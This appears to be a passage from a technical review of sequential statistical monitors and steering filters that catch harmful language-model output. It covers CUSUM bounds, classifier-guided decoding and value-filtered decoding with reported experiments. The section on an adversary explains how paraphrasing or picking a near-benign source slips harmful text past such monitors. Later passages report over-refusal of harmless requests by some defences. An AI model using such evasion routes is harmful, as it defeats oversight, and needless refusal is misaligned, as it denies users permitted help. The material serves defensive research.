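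| How often the harmless source writes A | Average change per token | Eventual false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the benign model) | −0.83 | 0.4% |
| 30% | −0.55 | 3.4% |
| 40% | −0.28 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 100% |
| 60% | +0.28 | 100%, after 20 tokens on average |

The limit fails well before the drift turns positive. A source that writes A 40% of the time is closer to the benign model than to the harmful one, yet a fifth of its texts trigger the alarm. The martingale argument requires the average of the ratio p_H / p_B to be at most one, which is stricter than requiring the average of its logarithm to be negative. In this example, only sources that write A at most 20% of the time meet that condition. A source that writes A 50% of the time has no drift, but its ratio still crosses the boundary by chance in 69% of 100-token texts.

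An operator can create a third source by accident. If the operator computes the benign model's probabilities at a temperature of 1 but generates the text at a temperature of 2, A appears 33% of the time instead of 20%, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.4% to 6%. The monitor has to use the probabilities after all the decoding settings have been applied.

In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) monitored a small model's solutions to mathematics problems with a score that measures repetition and uncertainty. Their null hypothesis was that the score's average in healthy text is no higher than a set baseline. With a baseline of 0.15, this hypothesis was wrong, so the evidence drifted upwards on almost all solutions and the alarm went off in 93 to 95% of them. They then raised the baseline to 0.41, a high score for a correct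 and complete solution. After the change, about 60% of the alarms fell on failing solutions, which made up 38% of all solutions, but the false alarm rate was still above the nominal 5%.

It might seem safest to use the served model itself as the benign model, since it is the source of all the text. The false alarm limit then holds exactly, but it covers the harmful answers as well. Suppose that the served model is the mixture described earlier, with a starting weight of w on the harmful component. The ratio of the harmful component to the whole mixture is

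p_H / (w × p_H + (1 − w) × p_B)

which can never exceed 1/w. If w is 5%, the ratio never passes 20, and a test with a boundary of 100 never intervenes. The benign hypothesis has to describe the served model's harmless answers only, and that distribution is harder to obtain.

### Many kinds of harmless and harmful text

An operator can reduce the risk of a third source by including more sources in the hypotheses. A monitor can use the smallest ratio over a list of benign models, which keeps the false alarm limit for each of them but slows detection. If the monitor instead averages the benign models into one, the limit holds only for the average, and the false alarm rate for one kind of harmless text can be much higher. If ten benign models have equal shares and α is 1%, text from one of them could trigger false alarms up to 10% of the time, as long as text from the others almost never did.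 Users who ask about computer security, for example, might bear nearly all the needless interventions even though the overall rate stayed within the limit.

A list also leaves gaps between its members. A worst-case pair covers a whole range of sources by testing the most similar harmless and harmful distributions in it. Suppose every harmless source produces A at most 40% of the time and every harmful source produces it at least 60% of the time. The worst-case pair is then 40% against 60%, so each A multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5 and each B multiplies it by two-thirds. The average multiplier is therefore at most one for every harmless source in the range, even if its probability of producing A changes within that range from one token to the next. The following table compares this test with the original one, both with an α of 1%.

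| Source of the text | Test of 20% against 80% | Test of 40% against 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, A 20% of the time | 0.4% false alarms | Under 0.001% |
| Harmless, A 40% of the time | 20% false alarms | 0.8% |
| Harmful, A 80% of the time | Caught after 6.7 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Harmful, A 60% of the time | Caught after 20 tokens | 60 tokens |

The worst-case test restores the limit but takes three times as long. If the harmless and harmful ranges overlap, the pair of distributions required for this test doesn't exist, and some harmful sources are indistinguishable from harmless ones. For real text, it isn't obvious how to define these ranges, because each prediction covers tens of thousands of tokens and depends on everything before it.

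On the harmful side, an operator usually either averages the alternatives or picks the best-fitting one, which Xie, Zou and colleagues call the generalized likelihood ratio. With ten harmful models, the largest ratio can be up to ten times the average. Since the average is a test martingale and the largest ratio isn't, an operator who uses the largest has to raise the boundary from 100 to 1,000 to guarantee the same limit on false alarms. That adds 2.3 nats to the boundary, the same amount that an equal average can lose. Averaging is optimal to a first approximation for almost any choice of weights, because the loss stays fixed and so becomes a smaller share of the evidence required as the boundary rises. At a boundary of 100, however, 2.3 nats is half of the 4.6 nats required with a single known alternative, so the test requires up to 50% more evidence.

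We learn little from either approach about harmful sources that are missing from the list, and there may be many. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the prompts in their training data from those in three safety benchmarks. It had an AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998, compared with 0.503 for telling apart two parts of the training data. So even prompt collections assembled for the same purpose can differ a great deal. By the drift formula, the test will catch an unlisted harmful source in the long run if that source is closer to one of the listed harmful models than to any of the benign ones.

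### Harm that begins partway through

Suppose that an answer starts harmlessly and turns harmful at some unknown token. The CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page published in 1954, handles this with its floor at zero:

new total = max(0, old total + log p_H − log p_B)

The test raises an alarm when the total reaches log b, for a chosen b. The total is at or above zero when the harm begins, however long the harmless introduction was.

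The floor also changes which kind of guarantee is possible. Each time the total returns to zero, harmless text has another small chance of reaching the boundary. In an endless harmless text these chances never run out, so a false alarm eventually occurs with probability one. An operator can control only the average time until a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives another reason for using this measure, which is that the probability of a false alarm before the change is not well defined if the time of the change is unknown.

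A detector can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm at the first token half the time and at the 60,000th token otherwise has an average run length of about 30,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that this can't happen for a large class of procedures, because their probability of a false alarm within t tokens is at most t / b. This bound doesn't require the observations to be independent.

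The gambler from the previous section helps explain why CUSUM belongs to this class. Suppose a new gambler arrives at every token with one dollar and starts betting against the benign hypothesis. After t tokens, the gamblers have brought t dollars in total. If the benign model generates the text, the bets are fair, so the gamblers' combined fortune averages at most t dollars, and the chance that it has reached b dollars by then is at most t / b. CUSUM tracks only the richest gambler, whose fortune can't exceed the combined total, so the same bound applies.

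This lets us convert an average run length into a limit on false alarms for a single answer. To keep false alarms below 1% over an answer of 300 tokens, b must be 30,000, which raises the evidence needed to 10.3 nats, compared with 4.6 for the one-sided test. At 0.1 nats per token, CUSUM takes about 103 tokens to react, wherever the harm begins. The one-sided test takes 46 tokens plus one for each harmless token before the harm begins, so CUSUM is faster when the harmless introduction is longer than about 57 tokens.

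Because a chatbot's answer has a maximum length, the operator can also limit the ordinary probability of a false alarm. Suppose one dollar is divided equally among 300 gamblers, one for each possible starting position, and each starts betting at that position. Their combined fortune is a test martingale, so the usual boundary of 100 limits the false alarm probability to 1%. A gambler who starts with 1/300 of a dollar must multiply it by 30,000 to reach 100 dollars, so an alarm requires as much evidence as before.

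The best evidence on reaction times in text concerns false statements rather than harmful ones. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested detectors on 2,700 generated texts in which people had marked the unsupported passages. Of these texts, 943 had at least one such passage, and the passages averaged about 11 tokens. The detectors use 33 measurements per token, including the generating model's log-probabilities. Itkin set each detector to an average run length of 100 tokens and measured how soon it reacted to the first unsupported token.

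| Detector | Average delay when it caught the passage | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The detector with the shortest delay also caught the fewest passages, so its speed partly reflects which ones it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delays were 56 to 66 tokens. An 11-token delay is also long enough for a typical unsupported passage to end, although harmful instructions would often last longer.

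An average run length of 100 tokens allows many false alarms. When the boundary is high, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed, so the average determines the chance of a false alarm in any given stretch of text, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* points out. On that approximation, about 70% of harmless texts of 120 tokens, roughly the average length here, would set off at least one alarm. Itkin estimates that a false alarm rate of 1% per text would require about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens. The detectors would catch even fewer passages at that setting.

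Most of the improvement came from a better score for each token. The fastest detector in the table has a delay 19.3 tokens shorter than the slowest. The nonlinear score accounts for 12.9 of those tokens and adding up evidence accounts for 4.5. The rest is within the noise. A CUSUM that used an explicit likelihood ratio was slower than any of them, with a delay of about 41 tokens, because it assumed that the measurements followed simple bell curves, which describe the data badly.

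The study also checks the theory for dependent data. For the recurrent detector, the formula for independent observations predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, and the asymptotic formula that allows for dependence predicts about 126. The actual delay was 11.5 tokens. The detector's score changes slowly, over about 22 tokens, so most detections happen too early for the long-run average to apply. An operator who needs to know the delay would do better to measure it than to rely on either formula.

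### An adversary who chooses the text

The false alarm limit holds even if an attacker knows both models and the boundary, and writes prompts to get harmful text past the monitor. The limit applies to text that the benign model generates, and it holds separately for every prompt, so no choice of prompts can raise the false alarm rate above α. An attacker could break the limit only by changing the source of the harmless text, for example by controlling the temperature or writing part of the answer.

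The limit on missed detections has no such protection. A β of 5% means that the test misses at most 5% of texts drawn from the harmful model. The attacker's text comes from another source, q, which the attacker chooses because its text is harmful and has a low ratio. If q is closer to the benign model than to the harmful one, the drift is negative, so text from q tends to look more benign to the monitor as it gets longer. In the two-token example, if a harmful source writes A 20% of the time, the test catches it 0.4% of the time, which is the same as the false alarm rate for the benign model.

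A strict false alarm limit also leaves the attacker many texts to choose from. With an α of 1%, at least 99% of the benign model's probability lies on texts that pass, and the attacker needs only one harmful text among them. Even a text that is very improbable under the benign model passes if its probability under the harmful model never reaches 100 times as much. Rewording a harmful text may be enough to get it through. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues described earlier, a log ratio that ranked every original answer correctly was right on only about 2% of paraphrases.

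A worst-case pair can extend the limit on the miss rate to a whole range of harmful sources, but an attacker can use a source outside that range. Testing the monitor against known attacks measures its miss rate for those attacks, but an attacker who sees the results can choose a different attack.

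## How does steering with a safety classifier fit the same test?

A classifier that estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to be harmful can supply a likelihood ratio without a benign and a harmful language model. It can also avoid the problem of text from a third source, if the two hypotheses concern how the answer will turn out and not which model wrote it. Bayes' rule connects the classifier to the ratio:

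odds of harm after reading the text = odds of harm before reading it × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10% of answers are harmful, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 9. Given the first half of an answer, a classifier outputs a 40% probability of harm, or odds of 2 to 3. Dividing these odds by the prior odds gives a likelihood ratio of 6, so this opening is six times as common among harmful answers as among harmless ones.

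The division works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the texts it scores at 40% are harmful. The division also needs the right starting odds. If half of the classifier's training examples were harmful, its starting odds are 1 to 1, and the same 40% corresponds to a ratio of 2/3, which is weak evidence that the answer is harmless.

### Older ways to steer with a classifier

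Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, applied Bayes' rule to a network that can write either toxic or non-toxic text, depending on a label in front of the text. They score each candidate token under both labels, compute the probability that the text including that token is non-toxic, and steer the served model with

steered ∝ p(token) × P(non-toxic | text so far and token)^ω

where ω is a weight above one. Two passes through the network score every candidate, while an ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of 20,000 or more tokens.

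In principle, this rule keeps the running total that the usual contrastive decoder lacks, because Bayes' rule uses the probability of the whole text so far. If the served model were the mixture of two sources described earlier and ω were one, the rule would give the exact correction for that mixture. But Krause and colleagues divide each text's log-probability by its length, which they found more robust for texts of different lengths, so the evidence no longer accumulates. At 0.1 nats of evidence per token, the odds after 100 tokens should be about 22,000 to 1, but after the division they are about 1.1 to 1 at any length, apart from a learned scaling factor.

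Human raters scored the toxicity of GPT-2's text from 1 to 3. The guiding network lowered the average from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how the researchers trained it, and the quality of the language did not decline.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, dropped the second language model. They trained a classifier on unfinished texts, labelling each one by how the finished text turned out. For safety, such a classifier would estimate the value function V, the probability that the served model's finished answer will be safe. The rule is

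steered ∝ p(token) × V(text so far and token)

Predicting the finished text allows the system to plan. In one of Yang and Klein's poetry examples, a ten-syllable line had to rhyme with "fear". The system wrote "pretty" just before the last word because it led naturally to "clear". A harmless word that tends to lead to dangerous instructions would get a low V for the same reason. On an automatic check, the steered GPT-2 completed 44% of couplets correctly, compared with none for plain GPT-2, 21% for a version trained on the task, and 45% for Shakespeare's own lines. Yang and Klein also tested topic and formality, but not safety.

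With an exact V, this rule does something that the contrastive rule can't. V is always the average of its possible next values, weighted by the served model's probabilities. The products p(token) × V therefore add up to the current V, and normalising means dividing by it. Over a whole answer, each intermediate V appears once above the line and once below, so they all cancel:

steered probability of an answer = original probability × (final V / starting V)

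The final V is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The rule therefore gives the same distribution as generating complete answers and throwing away the unsafe ones. Yang and Klein point out that multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant would steer more strongly but would depart from Bayes' rule. GeDi's ω departs from it in a similar way.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, put the value in an exponent:

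steered ∝ p(token) × e^(λV)

The exponential rule maximises λ times the average V, minus the KL divergence from the served model, so λ is a trade-off weight like the contrast weight γ. For two tokens with values of 0.9 and 0.1, the previous rule multiplies the odds of choosing the safer one by 9. The exponential rule multiplies them by 2.2 when λ is 1 and by about 3,000 when λ is 10.

Steering a small PaLM 2 model one token at a time this way did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. Generating several blocks of tokens and keeping the one with the highest value worked much better, though not as well as choosing the best of several complete answers. The value estimates were rather poor, matching people's preferences in about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied the training signal.

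Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add a reward to the served model's score for each of the most probable tokens:

score = served model's score + w × reward(text so far and token)

Here w is the weight on the reward. They trained their reward model on pairs of complete answers, so its score for an unfinished answer isn't an estimate of V. Like the implicit reward, the score has no common zero point across prompts. Measured by the same reward model, the average reward was about 20% higher than with greedy decoding, but it fell again when w was too large. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

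*Root Defense Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) relies most heavily on the classifier. Its decoder takes the served model's most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest classifier score, whatever its probability. The classifier reads the model's internal state and was trained on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. After a harmful request, it scores the words of a refusal as more "harmful" than the words of a compliant answer, so the decoder can find refusals by picking the highest score. A cutoff on the same score would flag refusals before compliant answers, so the score is useful for ranking tokens but is not a probability of harm.

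The experiments also measure the refusal rate on harmless requests, which the original tests of SafeDecoding did not. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over three benchmarks, and the percentage of harmless XSTest requests it refused.

| Model | Complied: no defence | SafeDecoding | Classifier | Refused: no defence | SafeDecoding | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
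| Vicuna-7B | 42.3 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4 | 64 | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 28.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 20 | 72 | 12 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 60 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 64 | 12 |

SafeDecoding's protection came with a very high false alarm rate on these requests, while the classifier added no refusals. This may be partly because the classifier can choose only among the served model's own top tokens. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the decoder can't refuse if none of those tokens begins a refusal and can't answer if all of them do.

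### Testing the outcome instead of the source

Unlike these rules, value-filtered decoding, by Einbinder and colleagues, comes with a limit on false alarms. Its H0 is that the served model's answer, if left alone, will end up safe, and its H1 is that it will end up unsafe. The "benign source" is the served model restricted to answers that turn out safe, and the "harmful source" is the same model restricted to the rest. Every answer, whatever its topic or style, belongs to one of these two sources, so there is no third.

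The decoder removes every token that would take V below a cutoff c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged:

steered ∝ p(token) if V(text so far and token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

The filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the served model of any distribution that avoids the forbidden tokens. If two candidates have values of 0.98 and 0.94, the exponential rule with λ = 10 multiplies the odds between them by about 1.5, while a filter with a cutoff of 0.3 leaves those odds unchanged.

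In one example, the request was to open all the fire hydrants in a town. The served model's response warned that tampering with hydrants is illegal without "permission", then gave a step-by-step guide. The filtered version used "authorization" at the same point and then advised against trying. The two words mean nearly the same thing, but they led to different answers.

To derive the false alarm limit, let p (with no token after it) be the probability that the served model's answer to a given prompt is safe. This is also the value of V before the first token. Let S be the likelihood ratio of the text so far, meaning its probability among answers that end unsafe divided by its probability among answers that end safe. Bayes' rule then gives

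(1 − V) / V = S × (1 − p) / p

and therefore

S = (1 − V) / V × p / (1 − p)

S starts at one and is a test martingale under H0, like any likelihood ratio between two complete distributions. Suppose that p is 0.9 and that the next token is either X or Y:

| Token | Probability | V afterwards | S afterwards | Probability if the answer ends safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.133 |
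| Y | 0.80 | 0.975 | 0.23 | 0.867 |

Weighted by the last column, S averages 0.133 × 6 + 0.867 × 0.23 = 1, as a fair bet should.

V falls below c exactly when S rises above (1 − c) / c × p / (1 − p). By Ville's inequality, the share of safe answers on which this ever happens is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the limit is 4.8%.

Counting answers gives the same number. Of 1,000 answers to this prompt, about 900 would end safe and 100 unsafe. Suppose we stop each answer when V first falls below 0.3. A stopped answer has less than a 30% chance of ending safe, so on average at least 70% of the stopped answers would have ended unsafe. Since only 100 answers end unsafe, we can stop at most 143, of which at most 43 would have ended safe, or 4.8% of the 900 safe answers.

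If p is 0.2 and c is still 0.3, the formula gives a limit of 171%, which rules nothing out. V then starts below the cutoff, so the filter is already needed at the first token. The limit is informative only when c is smaller than p.

For a mixture of prompts, the limit on the average rate uses the same formula, with the overall share of safe answers in place of p. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, 84% of the served model's answers were harmless, so a cutoff of 0.3 would give a limit of 8.2%. As with an average over benign models, the rate can be much higher in some cases, here for prompts that usually produce unsafe answers.

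If V were exact, the missed detection rate would be zero. V is 0 for a complete unsafe answer and 1 for a complete safe one, and 0 is below every cutoff. If p is at least c, the filter wouldn't run out of tokens either, because the current V is an average of the next values, so at least one candidate must have a V at least as high. The unsafe answers that remain in the experiments must therefore come from errors in the estimate of V or from shortcuts in the implementation.

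### When V is only an estimate

Nobody knows the exact V of a real language model, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small network that takes the served model's internal state as input. To train this network, they generated 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and had another language model label every answer safe or unsafe.

An estimate of V can break the false alarm limit because its average next value may not equal its current value, so the S computed from it may not be a martingale. In the example with X and Y, an exact V never falls below 0.3 at this step. If the network wrongly gives X a value of 0.25, the filter rejects X, which begins 13.3% of safe answers. The false alarm rate is then nearly three times the 4.8% limit.

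Errors of this kind are likely. The trained network ranks answers well, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, but its probabilities differ from the actual frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. One possible cause is that training gives extra weight to unsafe answers because they are rare.

Conformal risk control restores a limit on the false alarm rate without requiring accurate probabilities. The operator collects a calibration set of safe answers that the served model wrote without the filter, and records the lowest estimated V in each. A filter with cutoff c would have intervened on an answer exactly when its lowest value is below c, so one pass through the data is enough to compute the false alarm rate for every cutoff. The operator then picks the highest cutoff that keeps this rate slightly below the target.

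Suppose there are 860 safe answers and the target α is 5%. The procedure sets the cutoff at the 43rd lowest of the recorded values. If a new safe answer comes from the same process, its lowest value is equally likely to take any of the 861 possible ranks. The chance that it falls below the cutoff is therefore 43/861, or just under 5%.

This argument holds for any score, including a bad one. A bad score only forces the operator to choose a cutoff that catches less harm. The deployed guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the likelihood ratio or Ville's inequality, although they explain why a threshold on V is a sensible test.

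The guarantee is an average over prompts and possible calibration sets. With 860 answers, the true rate for a particular cutoff would usually lie between about 3.6% and 6.5%. The guarantee no longer holds if the prompts change after calibration.

Calibration is easier here than for the robot controller described earlier, whose designers had to repeat calibration because steering changed the scores. A false alarm depends only on whether the filter intervenes at all, and until it does, the text is exactly what the served model would have written.

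### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues used three served models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. At each step, the decoder draws one token and keeps it if its estimated V passes the cutoff. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more tokens and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest estimated V if all fail. The baselines were ordinary decoding, ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, which accepts or rejects candidates at random according to their value. All the steering methods used the same estimate of V.

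The researchers ran each method at five strengths and plotted safety against helpfulness and against similarity to the served model's original answer. At the same level of safety, the filter's answers stayed much closer to the originals than the baselines' answers did. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as the baselines' or better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it showed no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

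The similarity result partly reflects how the two methods choose tokens. The filter keeps the served model's randomly drawn token unless that token fails, so many of its answers are identical to the originals. ARGS always takes the token with the highest score, so its answer would usually differ from a randomly drawn one even if the reward had almost no weight. Still, the filter's behaviour is an advantage for an operator who wants to leave most answers unchanged.

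The next table shows how much the filter changed at each target false alarm rate.

| Target α | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Unchanged, HH-RLHF | Harmless, BeaverTails | Unchanged, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 87% | 85% |
| 25% | 90% | 64% | 86% | 69% |
| 45% | 94% | 44% | 90% | 48% |
| 65% | 96% | 31% | 93% | 31% |
| 85% | 96% | 13% | 95% | 15% |

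The measured rate of intervention on safe answers followed the target closely, so the calibration worked. But at a target of 5%, safety did not measurably improve, and raising the harmless share on HH-RLHF by ten percentage points required changing nearly half of all safe answers.

The filter's failure at 5% doesn't seem to come mainly from missing harmful answers. On HH-RLHF, it changed about 17% of all answers at that setting. Safe answers can account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so the other 13 must be answers that would have ended up unsafe. Without the filter, 16% of all answers would have been unsafe, so by this rough calculation it intervened on about 80% of them, and on about 75% for BeaverTails. Most of the replacements must have been unsafe too.

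A low cutoff probably explains this. To spare 95% of safe answers, the operator has to set c low, and the filter then accepts any replacement whose estimated V is even slightly above c. A monitor only has to raise an alarm at the first crossing, but a filter also has to find a better continuation, and sometimes it finds a worse one. When asked how to manipulate people emotionally, the served model gave an answer that the judge labelled safe, while the filtered version went on to list tactics and was labelled unsafe.

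Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a filter tolerates errors in V better than an exponential rule does. Under the exponential rule with λ = 10, errors of at most 0.1 in each estimate can shift up to 46% of the probability at one position. The filter is unaffected by such errors if no candidate's value is within 0.1 of the cutoff, but it can be affected more than the exponential rule if many are. To test this, they added random noise to the estimates. The table gives the share of harmless answers, with noise as a multiple of the estimate's normal variation within an answer.

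| Dataset | Method | No noise | Noise × 1 | Noise × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Filter | 0.935 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
| HH-RLHF | Controlled Decoding | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Filter | 0.935 | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Controlled Decoding | 0.795 | 0.825 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | Filter | 0.925 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| BeaverTails | Controlled Decoding | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.870 |

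The filter did better than Controlled Decoding in 14 of the 15 comparisons, which include two lower noise levels. The gap was already there without noise, so this is limited evidence of robustness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter ran at a target α of 85%, which the researchers advise against, and left only 12% of answers unchanged. Controlled Decoding ran with λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths in the main experiments. At that strength, it can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22. The researchers chose these settings to match the two methods' estimated safety constraints, but the interventions differ greatly in strength. Noise also lowered the filter's score on PKU-SafeRLHF by up to 8.5 points, while Controlled Decoding's score never fell below its starting point.

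Llama-3.1-8B supplied the safety labels for training the estimate of V, judged the harmlessness of the results, and was also one of the three served models. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, the filter learns to miss it too, and the evaluation doesn't count it. The researchers labeled 280 examples themselves and agreed with the judge on 91% of them. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, but 9% disagreement is large compared with some of the differences in the tables.

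### An unnecessary intervention is not the same as a refusal

In these experiments, an intervention counts as unnecessary if the filter rejects even one token of an answer that would have been safe without it. Changing a few words and leaving the answer just as helpful counts the same as turning it into a refusal. A target α of 5% therefore limits how often the filter interferes with safe answers, but not how much it degrades them.

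The served model's own refusals also count as safe answers, so the false alarm limit covers only the over-refusal that the filter adds. If the model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, H0 is true, and the filter is right by this definition to leave the refusal alone. A served model that refused every request would have p = 1 for every prompt and a false alarm limit of zero.

The helpfulness scores don't fill this gap because, under the judge's instructions, compliance is helpful even when the user asks for help with a crime, and a moral refusal is unhelpful. On HH-RLHF, the share of helpful answers fell from 50% to 42% as the target α rose from 5% to 85%. Some of that fall may come from harmful requests that the model rightly stopped answering, and some may come from harmless requests that it no longer answered well. Separating the two would require a separate refusal rate on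 harmless prompts, such as the one Zeng and colleagues measured on XSTest.

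## Do sequential likelihood ratio tests beat a single calibrated threshold?

Value-filtered decoding takes its cutoff from a calibration set, which works for any score. A likelihood ratio is therefore worth the extra effort only if it catches more harm than a simpler score at the same false alarm rate, or catches it sooner. Two studies that compared a ratio with a plain cutoff seem to disagree. Sadhuka and colleagues found that the ratio was much better than a plain cutoff at spotting AI agents that were about to fail. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that one cutoff on the raw score did about as well as the ratio and raised alarms earlier. Differences in the quality of their starting scores probably explain much of the disagreement.

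In both studies, the ratio compares how often a sequence of scores occurs in bad runs with how often it occurs in good ones, rather than comparing the probabilities from two language models.

### Turning scores into a ratio

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, December 2025, revised May 2026) monitors agents that work through a task in steps, such as searches or lines of reasoning. After each step, a second model called a verifier scores the work so far. H0 is that the final answer will be correct, and H1 is that it will be wrong. The test therefore concerns correctness, not harm, and the researchers mention harmful runs only as a future application.

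They estimate the ratio with Bayes' rule. For each step t, they train a logistic regression to predict from the first t scores whether the run will succeed. If it gives a probability of g, then

ratio = (1 − g) / g × π / (1 − π)

where π is the overall share of successful runs. This is the previous section's formula for S, with g in place of V.

An exact ratio would need no calibration, because Ville's inequality gives the threshold 1/α. An estimated ratio may not be a martingale, so Sadhuka and colleagues choose the threshold from data. They fit the regressions on half of the labelled runs. In the other half, they record the highest ratio each successful run reached. They choose one of these maxima as the threshold so that the true rate of false alarms stays within a limit for nearly every calibration set they might have drawn.

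For a target of 40%, they set the limit at 36% and allow a 4% chance of exceeding it. With 200 successful runs, the rule selects the 141st lowest maximum. About 30% of new successful runs will exceed that value. This is below the 40% target because the guarantee has to hold without relying on a lucky calibration set.

Stricter targets also need more data. By their formula, a 40% target requires at least 8 successful runs, a 5% target 116, and a 1% target 765. With fewer runs, the procedure sets the threshold at infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

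Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of mathematics and question answering. It kept false alarms below the target on all of them, and no other method that stayed below the target caught more failed runs. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a false alarm target of 40%.

| Method | Failed runs caught | False alarms |
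|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 78% | 31% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| Raw score, alarm below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |

(The second row uses a variant of the 1/α rule that lowers the threshold at random on the last step.)

Comparing 78% with 36% makes the ratio look better than it is, because the two methods had different false alarm rates. The same calibration procedure should give similar rates for any score that varies smoothly. The raw score's rate of 12% suggests that many runs tied for the lowest score, so no cutoff could come close to the target. This is plausible because the verifier was a chatbot that wrote its probability as text and may have often used round numbers.

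The third and fourth rows are two cutoffs on the same raw score. An operator who chose between them at random for each run could get a false alarm rate of 31% while catching about 55% of failed runs. By this estimate, the ratio's advantage on HotpotQA is about 23 percentage points, not 42.

The fourth row also shows that setting a threshold on the probability of success doesn't control the false alarm rate. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example with perfectly calibrated scores, in which 99% of runs score 0.005 and 1% score 0.5. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 of the low scorers and 500 of the high scorers succeed. A monitor that raises an alarm below 0.01 stops 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

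### A single cutoff on harmful text

Schirmer and colleagues propose a monitor that raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed cutoff. They set the cutoff either by conformal risk control or by a stricter method that, like the procedure in *E-valuator*, limits the false alarm rate for nearly every calibration set. They compared both versions with two versions of *E-valuator*, one with the 1/α threshold and one with the calibrated threshold, and gave all four monitors the same scores and calibration data.

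On the MATH dataset, they monitored solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The calibrated ratio and the stricter cutoff caught similar shares of the wrong solutions. On average, the cutoffs caught wrong solutions about halfway through, and the ratios much later.

The 1/α rule exceeded its limit on Mistral at targets of 5% and 10%, possibly in part because Mistral's low success rate left relatively few correct solutions for estimating the ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their variant of the rule, which stayed within its limits on only two of their six datasets.

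Two further datasets concern harm. Anthropic's red teaming data contains conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored each conversation after every turn. FineHarm, from *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), contains single answers to single prompts. A small model that Li and colleagues had trained on other FineHarm examples scored these answers token by token.

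All four monitors kept false alarms within their targets on both datasets. On the red teaming data, *E-valuator* with a calibrated threshold caught more of the harmful conversations than the other monitors, but its power stayed below 80%. On FineHarm, the single cutoffs caught the most, with power close to 100%. The single cutoffs raised alarms earlier on both datasets.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried scoring each step of Mistral's solutions without a verifier, using the log-probability Mistral gave to the step's least likely token. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model already calculates these probabilities. At a false alarm target of about 30%, power was about 50%, compared with more than 90% using a trained verifier's scores.

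That result is discouraging for monitoring text with the probabilities a decoder already has. But one model's log-probability mostly measures how surprising a token is, and a correct step can contain a surprising word. A log ratio between two models removes the surprise they share. The experiment also concerned mistakes in mathematics, so it doesn't settle how well a contrastive ratio would detect harm.

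### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in method can't explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. The calibrated threshold on the raw score, which did poorly on HotpotQA, is nearly the same procedure as the stricter cutoff that Schirmer and colleagues recommend. Both studies also used MATH, and the ratio found wrong solutions sooner than the threshold in one study and later in the other.

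The quality of the verifier is a more likely explanation. If its score were exactly the probability of success given everything so far, the earlier scores would add nothing and g would equal the latest score. By the formula above, the ratio would rise whenever the score fell, so a cutoff on one would be equivalent to a cutoff on the other. The history of scores can help only by correcting the verifier's mistakes, for example by averaging out noise.

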